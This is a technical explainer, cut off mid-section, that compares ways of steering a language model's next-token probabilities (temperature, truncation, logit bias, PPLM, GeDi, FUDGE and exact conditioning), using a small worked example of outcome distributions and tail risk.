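# Risk-sensitive control of text generation compared with PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and value-guided decoding

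## How a language model's next-token probabilities can be reweighted

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Controllable text generation covers techniques for making the text meet some condition, such as a positive tone or the absence of abuse, while keeping it fluent. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field. Many of the techniques retrain the model. Others leave the model unchanged and adjust the computed probabilities before the program draws a token.

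Reweighting a language model's next-token probabilities requires deciding how far to move each one, and on what grounds. In *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, Gagne and Dayan (2023) proposed basing this decision on a prediction of the whole range of ways the text might turn out. They called their scheme principled and much of the earlier work heuristic.

### From logits to a sampled token

The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the base model is the unmodified model. Given a prefix, the base model outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their total turns them into probabilities. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities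 are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to all three, such as 5, multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which the division cancels.

The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so small changes compound. If each of those probabilities is multiplied by 1.05, a forty-token text becomes about seven times as likely.

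Practitioners already adjust these probabilities routinely, for example by setting a temperature T, which divides every logit before exponentiation. At T = 0.5 the three tokens above get probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, and at T = 2 they get 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that vendors' default temperatures mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0.

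Truncation discards unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set grows when the probability is spread over more tokens. Roughly a dozen such rules are in use. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, point out that all but two of the rules they list sort the tokens by probability, keep everything down to some cutoff, and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum.

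Truncation helps more when plain sampling would often pick implausible tokens. La Rosa tested open-weight models on two question-answering benchmarks and found that no truncation rule beat plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0 where a model's accuracy held up as temperature rose, but every rule recovered some of the lost accuracy where it collapsed at 1.3. Steering carries a risk similar to that of high temperature, because a large enough weight can make a token likely even when the base model gives it almost no probability. Gagne and Dayan therefore truncate first, with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 50, and then steer among the remaining tokens.

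### Multiplying by a weight

Temperature and truncation are both special cases of one operation. Give each candidate token x a non-negative weight w(x), multiply, and renormalise:

p′(x) = w(x) · p(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of w(y) · p(y) over all tokens y.

Reweighting multiplies the base model's next-token probability p(x) by a weight w(x), then normalizes the results to give the new probability p′(x). Truncation gives a weight of 1 to the tokens it keeps and 0 to the rest. Temperature uses w(x) = p(x) raised to the power 1/T − 1, which depends only on the base probability at a given temperature T.

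Because probabilities come from exponentiated logits, multiplying a probability by w(x) is the same as adding log w(x) to the logit. A method described as biasing the logits may therefore be the same as one described as reweighting the probabilities. Many methods also multiply the added term by a control strength λ, which is equivalent to raising the weight to the power λ.

Multiplying all the weights by the same constant leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. Reweighting multiplies the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by the ratio of their weights, regardless of the other tokens' weights. A token with zero base probability stays at zero under any finite weight, so reweighting cannot restore tokens that truncation has removed.

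The formula does not specify where the weight comes from. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, drew theirs at random, giving every vocabulary token a bias that stayed fixed throughout generation. They tried many sets of biases, kept those that scored best on a small batch of validation problems, and combined the resulting answers to new problems by voting. The procedure raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a fully open model, from 63.3% to 81.3% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Much of that gain comes from the selection and voting, but good results alone still do not show that a weight had a sound rationale.

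### The text so far and the finished text

A person steering a model usually cares about the finished text. A score is a number given to that text, such as a rating of its sentiment or toxicity, or a reward. Gagne and Dayan used a separate classifier to rate the sentiment of complete sentences from −1 to 1.

A weight based on how the prefix reads now can differ from one based on how the text is likely to continue. For example, "I'd love to chat, but" consists mostly of friendly words, yet the sentence is clearly about to become a refusal.

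The second kind needs the outcome distribution, which is the distribution of scores we would get if the base model completed the same prefix many times. The probability of a score is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that receive that score. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines the same distribution for final answers to reasoning questions and tracks how it changes as the reasoning gets longer.

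Resampling completions from each position in a text is a brute-force way to measure how each token changes the distribution of outcomes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5's answers. On one question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the distribution suddenly concentrated on Mia Sara, a wrong answer. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, found a similar pattern in newer but small models. With hundreds of samples per position, the outcome distribution was mostly flat or slowly drifting, with sharp changes at a few tokens. For a steering method, this suggests that most tokens hardly affect the score and a few nearly decide it.

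The measurement takes a lot of compute. Halving the sampling error requires four times as many samples, and the main dataset in *Forking Fast* took 1.77 billion tokens for one hundred questions and two models. A steering method needs an estimate for every candidate token at every step. Some methods sample a few continuations during generation, as Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do for selected drafts in *Sampling for Quality*. Gagne and Dayan instead train a small network to predict the distribution from the base model's internal state, so the network's errors affect any steering based on it.

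### A small worked example

Suppose the next token after a prompt can be A, B or C, with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A ends the text with a score of 4, and C ends it with a score of 0. One more token follows B, and the text then scores 10 with probability 0.8 or −10 with probability 0.2. The base model can therefore write four texts.

| Finished text | Base probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
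| B, bad ending | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | −10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 |
| A | 0.50 | 4 |
| B, good ending | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 10 |

The last two columns show the outcome distribution for the prompt. Its mean, the average score weighted by probability, is 0.06 × (−10) + 0.20 × 0 + 0.50 × 4 + 0.24 × 10 = 3.8. Outputs that start with A average 4, those that start with C average 0, and those that start with B average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. B has the highest average but also accounts for all the worst outcomes, those that score −10. Someone who wants a high average would therefore make B more likely, while someone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes would make it less likely.

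Quantiles describe parts of the distribution that the mean does not show. The α-quantile is usually defined as the lowest score at or below which at least a fraction α of outcomes fall. The definition says "at least" because, with only four possible scores, the fraction rarely equals α exactly. The 0.05-quantile here is −10, the 0.25-quantile is 0, and the median (the 0.5-quantile) is 4. The lower tail is everything at or below a low quantile, and the upper tail is everything at or above a high one. At α = 0.05, the lower tail consists entirely of texts that begin with B. At α = 0.25, it contains 26% of all outcomes, with 20 percentage points from C and 6 from B, so which token looks dangerous depends on the choice of α.

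Steering can also make text less fluent and relevant, because those qualities come from the base model's probabilities. The standard measure of how far a new distribution p′ has moved from the base p is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under p′ of log(p′/p). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as p′ concentrates on outcomes that were unlikely under p. Swapping p and p′ generally gives a different number.

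If B now has a weight of 2 and the others stay at 1, the products are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, which total 1.3. Renormalisation divides each product by this total, giving new probabilities of 0.385, 0.462 and 0.154, so B's probability rises by about half rather than doubling. The mean score rises from 3.8 to 4.3, the share of −10 outcomes rises from 6% to 9.2%, and the KL divergence is 0.058 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Choosing B every time raises the mean to 6, the share of −10 outcomes to 20% and the divergence to 1.20 nats.

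Truncation can change these outcomes more than a steering weight does. Top-p at 0.75 removes C at the first step and the bad ending at the second, since the good ending alone has probability 0.8. This eliminates all the scores of 0 and −10 and raises the mean to 6.25, even though the rule doesn't use scores. Gagne and Dayan's setting of 0.95 would remove nothing here, but it removes many tokens from a real vocabulary of tens of thousands. If the extreme outcomes begin with rare tokens, truncation removes part of the tail before steering starts.

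Lowering the temperature for each token also has a different effect from lowering it for whole texts. A temperature of 0.5 squares the next-token probabilities and renormalises them, which gives B a probability of 0.237. Squaring and renormalising the probabilities of the four finished texts instead gives those that begin with B a total of only 0.174, because B's probability is split between two endings, and squaring the parts separately gives a smaller total than squaring their sum. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves more generally that low-temperature sampling does not sharpen the distribution over whole texts, since it ignores how the probability spreads out after the chosen token.

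### What should set the weight?

Ji and colleagues object to calling the standard decoding methods heuristics at all. Greedy decoding, temperature sampling, top-k and top-p each solve an explicit optimisation problem, they argue, which trades the model's score for a token against some preference about the shape of the distribution. Their point extends to steering. For any distribution q over next tokens,

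(average of log w under q) − KL(q‖p) = log Z − KL(q‖p′).

The right-hand side is largest when q equals p′, so the reweighted distribution is the best compromise between having a high log-weight and staying close to the base model.

This holds for every positive weight, including Dufour and colleagues' random ones, so being the solution to an optimisation problem does not distinguish a principled rule from a heuristic one. A stricter standard would require that the weight follow from a stated aim for the finished text, and that sampling with it achieve that aim.

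The literature has four main ways to choose the weight. Logit bias and PPLM (the Plug and Play Language Model) push towards the wanted property with a hand-tuned strength. GeDi and FUDGE use a second model, called a discriminator, to estimate the probability that the text has the wanted attribute, and weight the token by that probability. Value-guided methods such as the one in *Merge and Guide* (2025) multiply each token's probability by the exponential of the score expected to follow from it. Gagne and Dayan weight a token by the fraction of its predicted outcome distribution that lies below a chosen quantile of the prompt's outcome distribution.

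They claim that this last weight is a principled way to generate text from a chosen tail, whereas many of the other reweighting schemes are heuristic. They acknowledge that methods based on expected scores also look ahead, but say that no earlier work had estimated the distribution of scores and targeted particular quantiles of it. They give this as their reason for not comparing their method directly with the others, so the paper has no experimental comparison to support the claim.

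## Biasing the next token with a tuned strength: logit bias and PPLM

The simplest way to choose a weight is by trial and error, without scored training texts or a model that forecasts how the text will end. The user raises the probability of tokens that seem to go with the wanted property, reads a few outputs and adjusts the strength. If the property lies in the words themselves, as with a banned name or a topic's vocabulary, a forecast may add little. A rough signal can also work for less obvious properties, because the user can adjust the strength after reading the outputs.

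### Adding a constant to chosen tokens

Logit bias adds a number b to the logit of each chosen token, which gives the token a weight of e^b. OpenAI's API accepts values from −100 to 100. According to its reference, values between −1 and 1 make a token less or more likely, while values near −100 or 100 ban the token or make it the only choice. The effects differ this much because e^1 is about 2.7, while e^100 is a 44-digit number.

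A small logit bias may not change the output. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a guide to an early OpenAI model, shows this by asking for the capital of France. With a bias of −1 on " Paris", that token still had a probability of 0.20, against 0.18 for " par", so greedy decoding gave the same answer as before. A bias of −10 removed " Paris", and the model answered " paris" instead. The bias applies to specific tokens, and OpenAI warns that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens. Someone who wants to ban a word therefore has to find all its variants.

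Bag-of-words weighting gives the same boost to every word on a topic list. Dathathri and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline in the paper that introduced PPLM (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*):

p′(x) ∝ (1 + τ) · p(x) if x is on the list, and p(x) otherwise.

With τ set to 10, listed words get a weight of 11, equivalent to a logit bias of 2.4. The effect depends on their combined base probability s, which becomes 11s / (1 + 10s). A total of 0.1% rises to 1.1%, 10% rises to 55%, and 40% rises to 88%. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.016 nats when s is 0.1% and 0.63 nats when s is 10%. The same setting therefore barely changes the next-token distribution after a prefix where the topic words don't fit naturally, but changes it greatly where some of them do.

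This crude method can still work well. In *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization*, Braun, Mucsányi and Bahrainian (2025) steered news summaries by Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B towards one of an article's two main topics. They added a constant to the logits of 25 words for that topic and their spelling variants. This raised the share of topic vocabulary, while two standard measures of similarity to human-written summaries stayed stable. When the constant exceeded 10, the summaries consisted almost entirely of topic words. Naming the topic in the prompt roughly doubled the topic scores but lowered the quality scores, probably because the models began by repeating the instruction.

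Braun and colleagues also tried multiplying the topic words' logits by a factor, which worked worse. Gemma's logits were mostly negative, so raising them took a factor below 1, while Llama's were positive and needed a factor above 1. The rule is flawed because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but alters the effect of multiplying only some of the logits.

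The best rule tested raised a topic word's logit only if the base model already gave the word at least a set probability. The new logit matched or slightly exceeded the highest logit among all tokens. Lowering the probability threshold raised topic scores steadily, with no meaningful loss of quality, and the threshold needed less tuning for each model than the constant did. The rule makes the weight depend on the prefix, but only through the word's current probability. Each experiment used only 25 or 50 articles and automatic measures, with no human ratings.

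### Learning one bias for every token

A bias can also be learned from rewards. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned one number for each token in the vocabulary and added the same vector to the logits at every step. They estimated this vector from sampled answers, whereas Dufour and colleagues drew theirs at random. The method is meant for cases where a provider gives no access to a model's weights.

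Their derivation shows when one vector is enough. Suppose the aim is a high average reward, minus τ times the KL divergence from the base model. The ideal logit correction for token x is then log Z(prefix, x), where Z is the average of exp(reward/τ) over the base model's completions once x has been added. A fixed vector δ achieves the same result if, for every prefix and token,

log Z(prefix, x) = δ(x) + c(prefix).

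Renormalisation cancels c(prefix), so what must stay constant is the advantage of one token over another.

A fixed bias vector cannot match the ideal correction when that correction favours different tokens after different prompts. In the worked example above, with τ = 5 and the score as the reward, the ideal correction for B is 0.98 higher than A's because B leads to the good ending 80% of the time. If B led to the good ending only 20% of the time after some other prompt, its ideal correction there would be 0.34 lower than A's.

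To estimate the vector, Cohen and colleagues sampled answers from the base model and scored them. For each occurrence of a token, they divided exp(reward/τ) by the token's base probability at that position, so that common tokens gained no advantage from their frequency. For each token, they summed these values and divided by the total number of sampled positions. They then added a small constant to steady the estimates for rare tokens and took the logarithm.

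They also proved a lower bound on the improvement. It includes a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the fixed vector and the ideal correction, and with the square root of the text's length. For a right-or-wrong reward and a limit of 2,048 tokens, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the mismatch, measured across the whole vocabulary at the worst prefix, is below about 0.016. This condition is hard to meet, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

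On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the bias vector raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 30.3% to 33.1% on 5,000 problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but this was only three more correct answers out of 45. When Cohen and colleagues rewarded short answers instead, the mean length on MATH fell from 941 to 864 tokens for Llama and from 316 to 299 for Gemma-2-9B, but barely changed for Qwen3-4B. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights inside the model, shortened Llama's answers to 466 tokens, but it trained about ten million parameters, compared with about 128,000 for the bias vector.

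The learned values help explain these modest gains. On the accuracy task, the vector favoured tokens that end a solution or mark its final answer. It suppressed tokens such as "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson", which the base model tended to produce when it drifted into a new exercise or a tutorial. A fixed vector can correct these habits because they are unhelpful after almost any prefix, but it cannot encode which theorem to apply, because that depends on the problem.

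### Biasing towards a writer's style

Another cheap signal comes from counting which words follow which in a body of text. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, built tables of single tokens, pairs and triples from *Don Quixote*, news headlines and scientific abstracts. At each step, the method changed the logits of TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model, as follows:

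new logit = old logit + λ · Σ wₙ · log Pₙ(x | the last n − 1 tokens).

Pₙ is the frequency of token x in the relevant table, and the weights for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Unlike a fixed bias, this signal depends on the prefix, but only on its last two tokens.

Ahmed tried 14 values of λ from 0 to 1 on 20 prompts and measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. Only the *Don Quixote* bias at λ = 0.1 lowered perplexity under both the style tables (from 4,751 to 3,578) and the base model (from 43.4 to 21.1). For the headlines and abstracts, every non-zero λ made the style fit worse. Asking for the style of Cervantes in the prompt improved perplexity under the *Don Quixote* style tables by 76.7%, compared with 24.7% for the best bias.

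Ahmed attributes the failures to a clash between a signal with very little context and a model with a lot of it. Another possible cause is that the formula, as described, penalises the target vocabulary relative to all other tokens. It changes only the logits of tokens found in the tables for the current context, and it never raises them, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. For example, if a token follows the last two tokens half the time in *Don Quixote*, the triples table alone lowers its logit by 0.42 at λ = 1, while a token that never appears in the book keeps its logit unchanged. This would help explain why the share of generated tokens found among the headlines' common words fell from 0.83 to 0.45 as λ rose to 0.9.

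The results are therefore weak evidence against style biases in general. They also show how misleading a perplexity score can be. In one *Don Quixote* sample at λ = 0.4, the model repeated the same few sentences about rain and waves, yet the text scored better on both measures than the unsteered version.

### How PPLM changes the probabilities

PPLM changes the logits indirectly. It keeps the language model's weights fixed but changes its hidden activations, the intermediate numbers from which the model computes the logits. A transformer, the standard design for language models, stores vectors called keys and values for each token it has processed. Later predictions depend on the earlier text only through this cache of keys and values, so changing the cache changes the probabilities of later tokens.

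The direction of the change comes from an attribute model, which estimates how probable a wanted attribute a is, given text x. Dathathri and colleagues used two kinds. For topics, the model is the logarithm of the total next-token probability of a list of words, which requires no training. For sentiment, it is a single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute, trained on film reviews using the base model's hidden activations averaged over the text.

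To generate one token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the base model on the prefix and computes log p(a|x) with the attribute model.
2. It computes the gradient of that quantity with respect to the cache, which is the direction of change that raises it fastest. It then updates the change to the cache, ΔH, by ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient, α is the step size and γ controls how strongly the length of the gradient affects the step.
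3. It repeats this update, three times for topics and ten for sentiment in the main experiments.
4. It runs the model with the changed cache, which gives new next-token probabilities q(x).
5. It mixes q with the base probabilities p and samples a token from the result.

The sentiment classifier has to judge the next token before the program has chosen it. Dathathri and colleagues therefore feed the model an average of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as input), weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The resulting gradient shows how to make the attribute more likely after one more token, but it does not estimate what happens over the rest of the text.

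If the program followed this gradient alone, it would soon find activations that the attribute model rates highly but that produce unnatural text. PPLM has two safeguards. The update in step 2 also includes a gradient that reduces the KL divergence between the changed and unchanged next-token distributions, with a coefficient of 0.01. The mixing in step 5 then uses a geometric average:

p′(x) ∝ q(x)^0.9 · p(x)^0.1.

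The exponent is usually 0.9 for topics. If the changed cache raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and there is one alternative token, the mixing lowers it to about 0.45. The mixing is the same as multiplying p(x) by the weight (q(x)/p(x))^0.9. PPLM therefore implies a weight for every token, but these weights result from how the whole network responds to the changed cache, and nobody sets them directly.

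That indirectness can be useful, because biasing the logits of a word list does not make related words outside the list more likely. In one of PPLM's science samples, the model wrote "question" and "philosophers" before "laws", the first word from the list. However, PPLM requires access to the model's internals, and its several backward passes per token make it slow to run. PPLM takes little work to set up, but logit bias takes almost none and adds almost no computation during generation.

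Finally, PPLM can generate several complete passages and use the attribute model to choose among them. Dathathri and colleagues usually drew ten, discarded the repetitive ones, and kept those with the highest attribute scores. This reranking evaluates finished text, but it can only choose from the passages already generated.

### PPLM's results on GPT-2

The 2019 experiments used GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters. Dathathri and colleagues separated the effects of the gradient steps and reranking, and asked people to judge the attribute and rate fluency from 1 to 5. The topic test used 420 passages per variant, spread over seven topics, and the sentiment test used 90.

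| Variant | On topic | Fluency, topic test | Intended sentiment | Fluency, sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient steps only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, almost all the improvement came from the gradient steps. GPT-2 rarely wrote about the wanted topic unprompted, so there were few on-topic samples for reranking to select. For sentiment, reranking alone did about as well as the gradient steps and produced much more fluent text. Combining the two worked far better than either alone, which suggests that the gradient steps made good candidates more common and reranking removed many of the failures.

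Weighted decoding did worse than the full PPLM method in direct comparisons. On topics, it reached 35.7% against PPLM's 47.8%, but the result varied by subject. For legal text, the word list reached 63.3%, while PPLM reached 40.6% in the four-variant test. For sentiment, the baseline multiplied each token's probability by the classifier's probability of the wanted sentiment, the same basic idea as GeDi and FUDGE. It reached 18.9%, no better than the unchanged model, against 61.1% for PPLM. PPLM's figures in both comparisons include reranking, so they overstate the gradient steps' contribution, especially for sentiment.

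PPLM also performed comparably to CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained from the start to follow codes for topic and style. In paired comparisons, PPLM scored 56.0% to CTRL's 50.0% on topics and 70.0% to 76.7% on sentiment. PPLM used only a word list or a thousand-parameter classifier, so these results were strong evidence at the time for such lightweight control. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) reports 73.8% for PPLM's sentiment control and 72.1% for its topic control, measured with automatic classifiers.

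The same procedure can steer text away from an attribute. Dathathri and colleagues reduced toxicity by reversing the gradient from a toxicity classifier. On prompts designed to provoke abuse, the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, the share fell from 10% to 6% on the first and from 12% to 4% on the second, but rose from 8% to 10% on the third.

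### What the strength setting leaves open

Dathathri and colleagues describe the user tuning the strength until the balance of attribute and fluency looks right. With the prefix "The potato" and the science word list, a step size of 0.01 produced a passage about researchers and genetically modified crops, and 0.05 produced endless repetitions of "experiment". Unusual pairings of prefix and topic needed two or three times the normal step size. Neither 0.01 nor 0.05 corresponds to a stated share of scientific texts or to any other property of the outcome distribution.

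Suppose a user in the worked example considers B a promising token and adds a bias to its logit. The second prompt in the table has the same next-token probabilities, but the probabilities of B's endings are swapped, so the bad ending has probability 0.8.

| Bias on B | Probability of B | Mean score | Share scoring −10 | Mean score, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 3.8 | 6.0% | 0.2 |
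| 1 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 10.8% | −1.9 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 5.2 | 15.2% | −3.9 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 5.7 | 17.9% | −5.1 |

The bias has the same effect on the next token at both prompts, but it raises the mean score at one and lowers it at the other. PPLM's classifier might distinguish the two prompts if the model's hidden activations already contain signs of the likely ending. But the classifier was trained to classify the text it was given, so its output doesn't estimate how the base model will finish.

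A user could sample many texts, measure their scores and adjust the bias until the average is right. At the first prompt, a bias of 1.61 on B gives a mean of 5, with 13.6% of texts scoring −10. Banning the token that begins the bad ending also gives a mean of 5, with no texts at −10. A user worried about rare failures would therefore also have to measure the tail, which can take many samples. The setting found for one prompt may not suit the next.

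Even the ban changes the relative proportions of the remaining texts. With it, 30% of texts still begin with B, and all of them now get the good ending. If we instead delete the bad text from the base model's outcomes and rescale the rest, only 0.24/0.94, or 25.5%, begin with B. The results differ because the ban changes the probabilities at the second token, after the program has sampled B at its original rate.

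Reranking has a more predictable effect and needs no tuned strength. If we draw ten complete texts from the base model at the first prompt and keep the one with the highest score, that text scores 10 if at least one of the ten does, which has probability 1 − 0.76^10, or about 94%. This assumes that we rank by the real score and draw from the unchanged model. PPLM ranks by its own attribute model, and its candidates come from a distribution that the gradient steps have altered by an unknown amount.

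## Reweighting by the probability of an attribute: GeDi and FUDGE

In the worked example, banning the bad ending left too many texts beginning with B, because the weights at the first token did not reflect the chance that a text beginning with B would end badly. GeDi and FUDGE both start from the idea that token weights should reflect this kind of chance. They treat steering as conditioning on an attribute. The user names the attribute, and the method tries to sample from the base model's texts that have it, in their original proportions.

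### Why weighting by the attribute's probability is exact

Let a be an attribute that any finished text either has or lacks, such as a score above 0. Write h(prefix) for the probability that the text will have the attribute if the base model completes the prefix. By Bayes' rule, the next-token probabilities among texts with the attribute are

p(x | prefix, a) = p(x | prefix) · h(prefix + x) / h(prefix).

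The divisor h(prefix) is the same for every candidate token, so renormalisation cancels it. The weight is therefore w(x) = h(prefix + x), the probability of the attribute after adding x.

Applying this weight at every step also gives the right probabilities for whole texts. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the product of the reweighted probabilities is

p(text) · [h(x₁) / h(prompt)] · [h(x₁x₂) / h(x₁)] · … · [h(text) / h(x₁…xₙ₋₁)] = p(text) · h(text) / h(prompt).

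The intermediate terms cancel. For a finished text, h is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. A text with the attribute therefore gets its base probability divided by h(prompt), and every other text gets zero. The result is exactly the base distribution conditioned on the attribute. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove the one-step rule for texts that must follow a formal grammar and identify it as a version of Doob's h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event.

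In the worked example, the weights for a score above 0 are 1, 0.8 and 0.

| First token | Base probability | Probability of a score above 0 | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.676 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.324 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.74, the share of the base model's texts that score above 0. If the program samples B, the next weights are 1 for the good ending and 0 for the bad one, so it always picks the good ending. The two remaining texts keep their original ratio of 0.50 to 0.24. If the attribute is instead "does not score −10", the weights are 1, 0.8 and 1, and B gets a probability of 25.5%, which the ban failed to produce.

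Exact conditioning also changes the base model as little as possible. For any distribution q whose texts all have the attribute,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p conditioned on a) − log h(prompt).

The first term on the right is zero only when q is the conditioned distribution, so no other q is as close to the base model. For that distribution, the divergence over whole texts is −log 0.74, or 0.30 nats. The rule has no control strength to tune. It meets the stricter standard for a principled weight because it follows from a stated aim for the finished text and achieves that aim.

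The user still has to choose the right attribute. Conditioning on a score above 0 raises the mean from 3.8 to 5.9 and eliminates the scores of −10, but it treats a score of 4 the same as a score of 10, so B's probability barely rises even though only B can lead to a 10. Any property of the finished text can serve as the attribute, including a score below a chosen quantile, which is the case Gagne and Dayan address.

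### Why the probability has to be estimated

One exact method that needs no weights is to draw complete texts from the base model and discard those without the attribute. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, point out that this can be very inefficient. If one text in 10,000 has the attribute, each accepted text takes 10,000 drafts on average.

Programs that force a model to write valid code or structured data use a rule that takes less computation. They remove tokens that can no longer lead to a valid text and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. In the worked example, this removes C at the first step and the bad ending at the second, which gives B a probability of 0.375 instead of 0.324. Alpay and Senturk prove that this masking matches exact conditioning at a given step only if every permitted token has the same chance of leading to a valid text. They also show that the KL divergence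 at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the highest chance to the lowest. Here the bound is log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.006.

The error can be much larger. Alpay and Senturk give an example with two valid texts, "a" and "ba". The base model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time, but it completes a valid text after 10% of the "a" openings and 1% of the "b" openings. With masking, 40% of texts still start with "b", compared with 6.25% under exact conditioning.

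Computing h exactly means adding up the probabilities of all continuations that have the attribute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that no fast method works for every model unless some counting problems considered hard can also be solved quickly. Their proof builds a model that first generates random true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula. The text then ends at once if the values satisfy the formula and runs longer otherwise. The probability that the text has the shorter length is therefore the fraction of possible assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing this probability would give the number of satisfying assignments, and counting those for an arbitrary formula is #P-hard.

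The proof implies that general-purpose methods have to approximate h, but it concerns the worst case, so good estimates may still be possible for ordinary attributes such as sentiment. GeDi and FUDGE both train a discriminator to approximate h, but in different ways.

### GeDi: comparing two versions of a language model

GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", uses a small language model to guide a larger one. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on labelled texts, each beginning with a code for its class, such as positive or negative, so the model learned next-token probabilities that depend on the code. They used this class-conditional language model to guide GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

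At each step, the program runs the guide twice on the same prefix, once with the wanted code c and once with the opposite code c̄. For each candidate token, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the extended text belongs to the wanted class:

P(c | text) = P(c) · P(text | c) / [P(c) · P(text | c) + P(c̄) · P(text | c̄)].

Suppose the two classes are equally common and the prefix is equally likely under both. If "delightful" has a next-token probability of 0.03 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative one, adding it raises the posterior probability of the positive class from 0.5 to 0.75. A guide trained on film reviews may make "cinematic" very likely, but if it does so equally under both codes, the posterior stays at 0.5. Comparing the two codes therefore cancels much of the guide's bias toward the subject of its training data.

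The procedure is fast because each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. An ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each candidate token. Krause and colleagues estimate that, with a typical vocabulary, their approach takes about 10,000 times less computation than such a classifier would.

In principle, the posterior is a forecast of the finished text's class as well as a description of the text so far, because P(text so far | c) includes all the ways in which texts of class c continue from that beginning. For a perfect guide, the posterior would be the share of labelled texts with this beginning that belong to class c. It could still differ from h, because the labelled texts are film reviews or online comments, whereas h depends on how the base model would continue.

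### Which parts of GeDi follow from Bayes' rule

Multiplying the base probability by the posterior follows from Bayes' rule. Krause and colleagues then made several changes, which they describe as heuristics that worked well but may not be optimal.

| Step | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the class posterior from two runs of the guide | None | Bayes' rule |
| Multiply the base probability by the posterior | Exponent of 1 | Bayes' rule |
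| Raise each text probability to the power α/t, where t is the length so far | α learned in training | Adjustment for varying lengths |
| Raise the posterior to the power ω | ω = 30 | Tuning |
| Remove tokens with a low posterior | ρ = 0.2, τ = 0.8 | Tuning |

Without the length adjustment, the weights in a long text can become nearly the same for every next token. Suppose each of 100 tokens is 1.1 times as likely under the wanted code. Their combined odds are about 13,800 to 1, so the posterior is close to 1 whatever the next token is. With α = 1, the adjustment replaces the combined odds with their geometric average, 1.1 to 1, which gives a posterior of 0.52.

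However, the adjustment also makes each new token count for less as the text grows. The exponent of 30 offsets this by an amount that depends on length, so the combination has no fixed relation to conditioning on the attribute. With α = 1 and the same posterior, a new token's evidence affects the weight three times as much as under Bayes' rule at the 10th token, equally at the 30th, and a quarter as much at the 120th.

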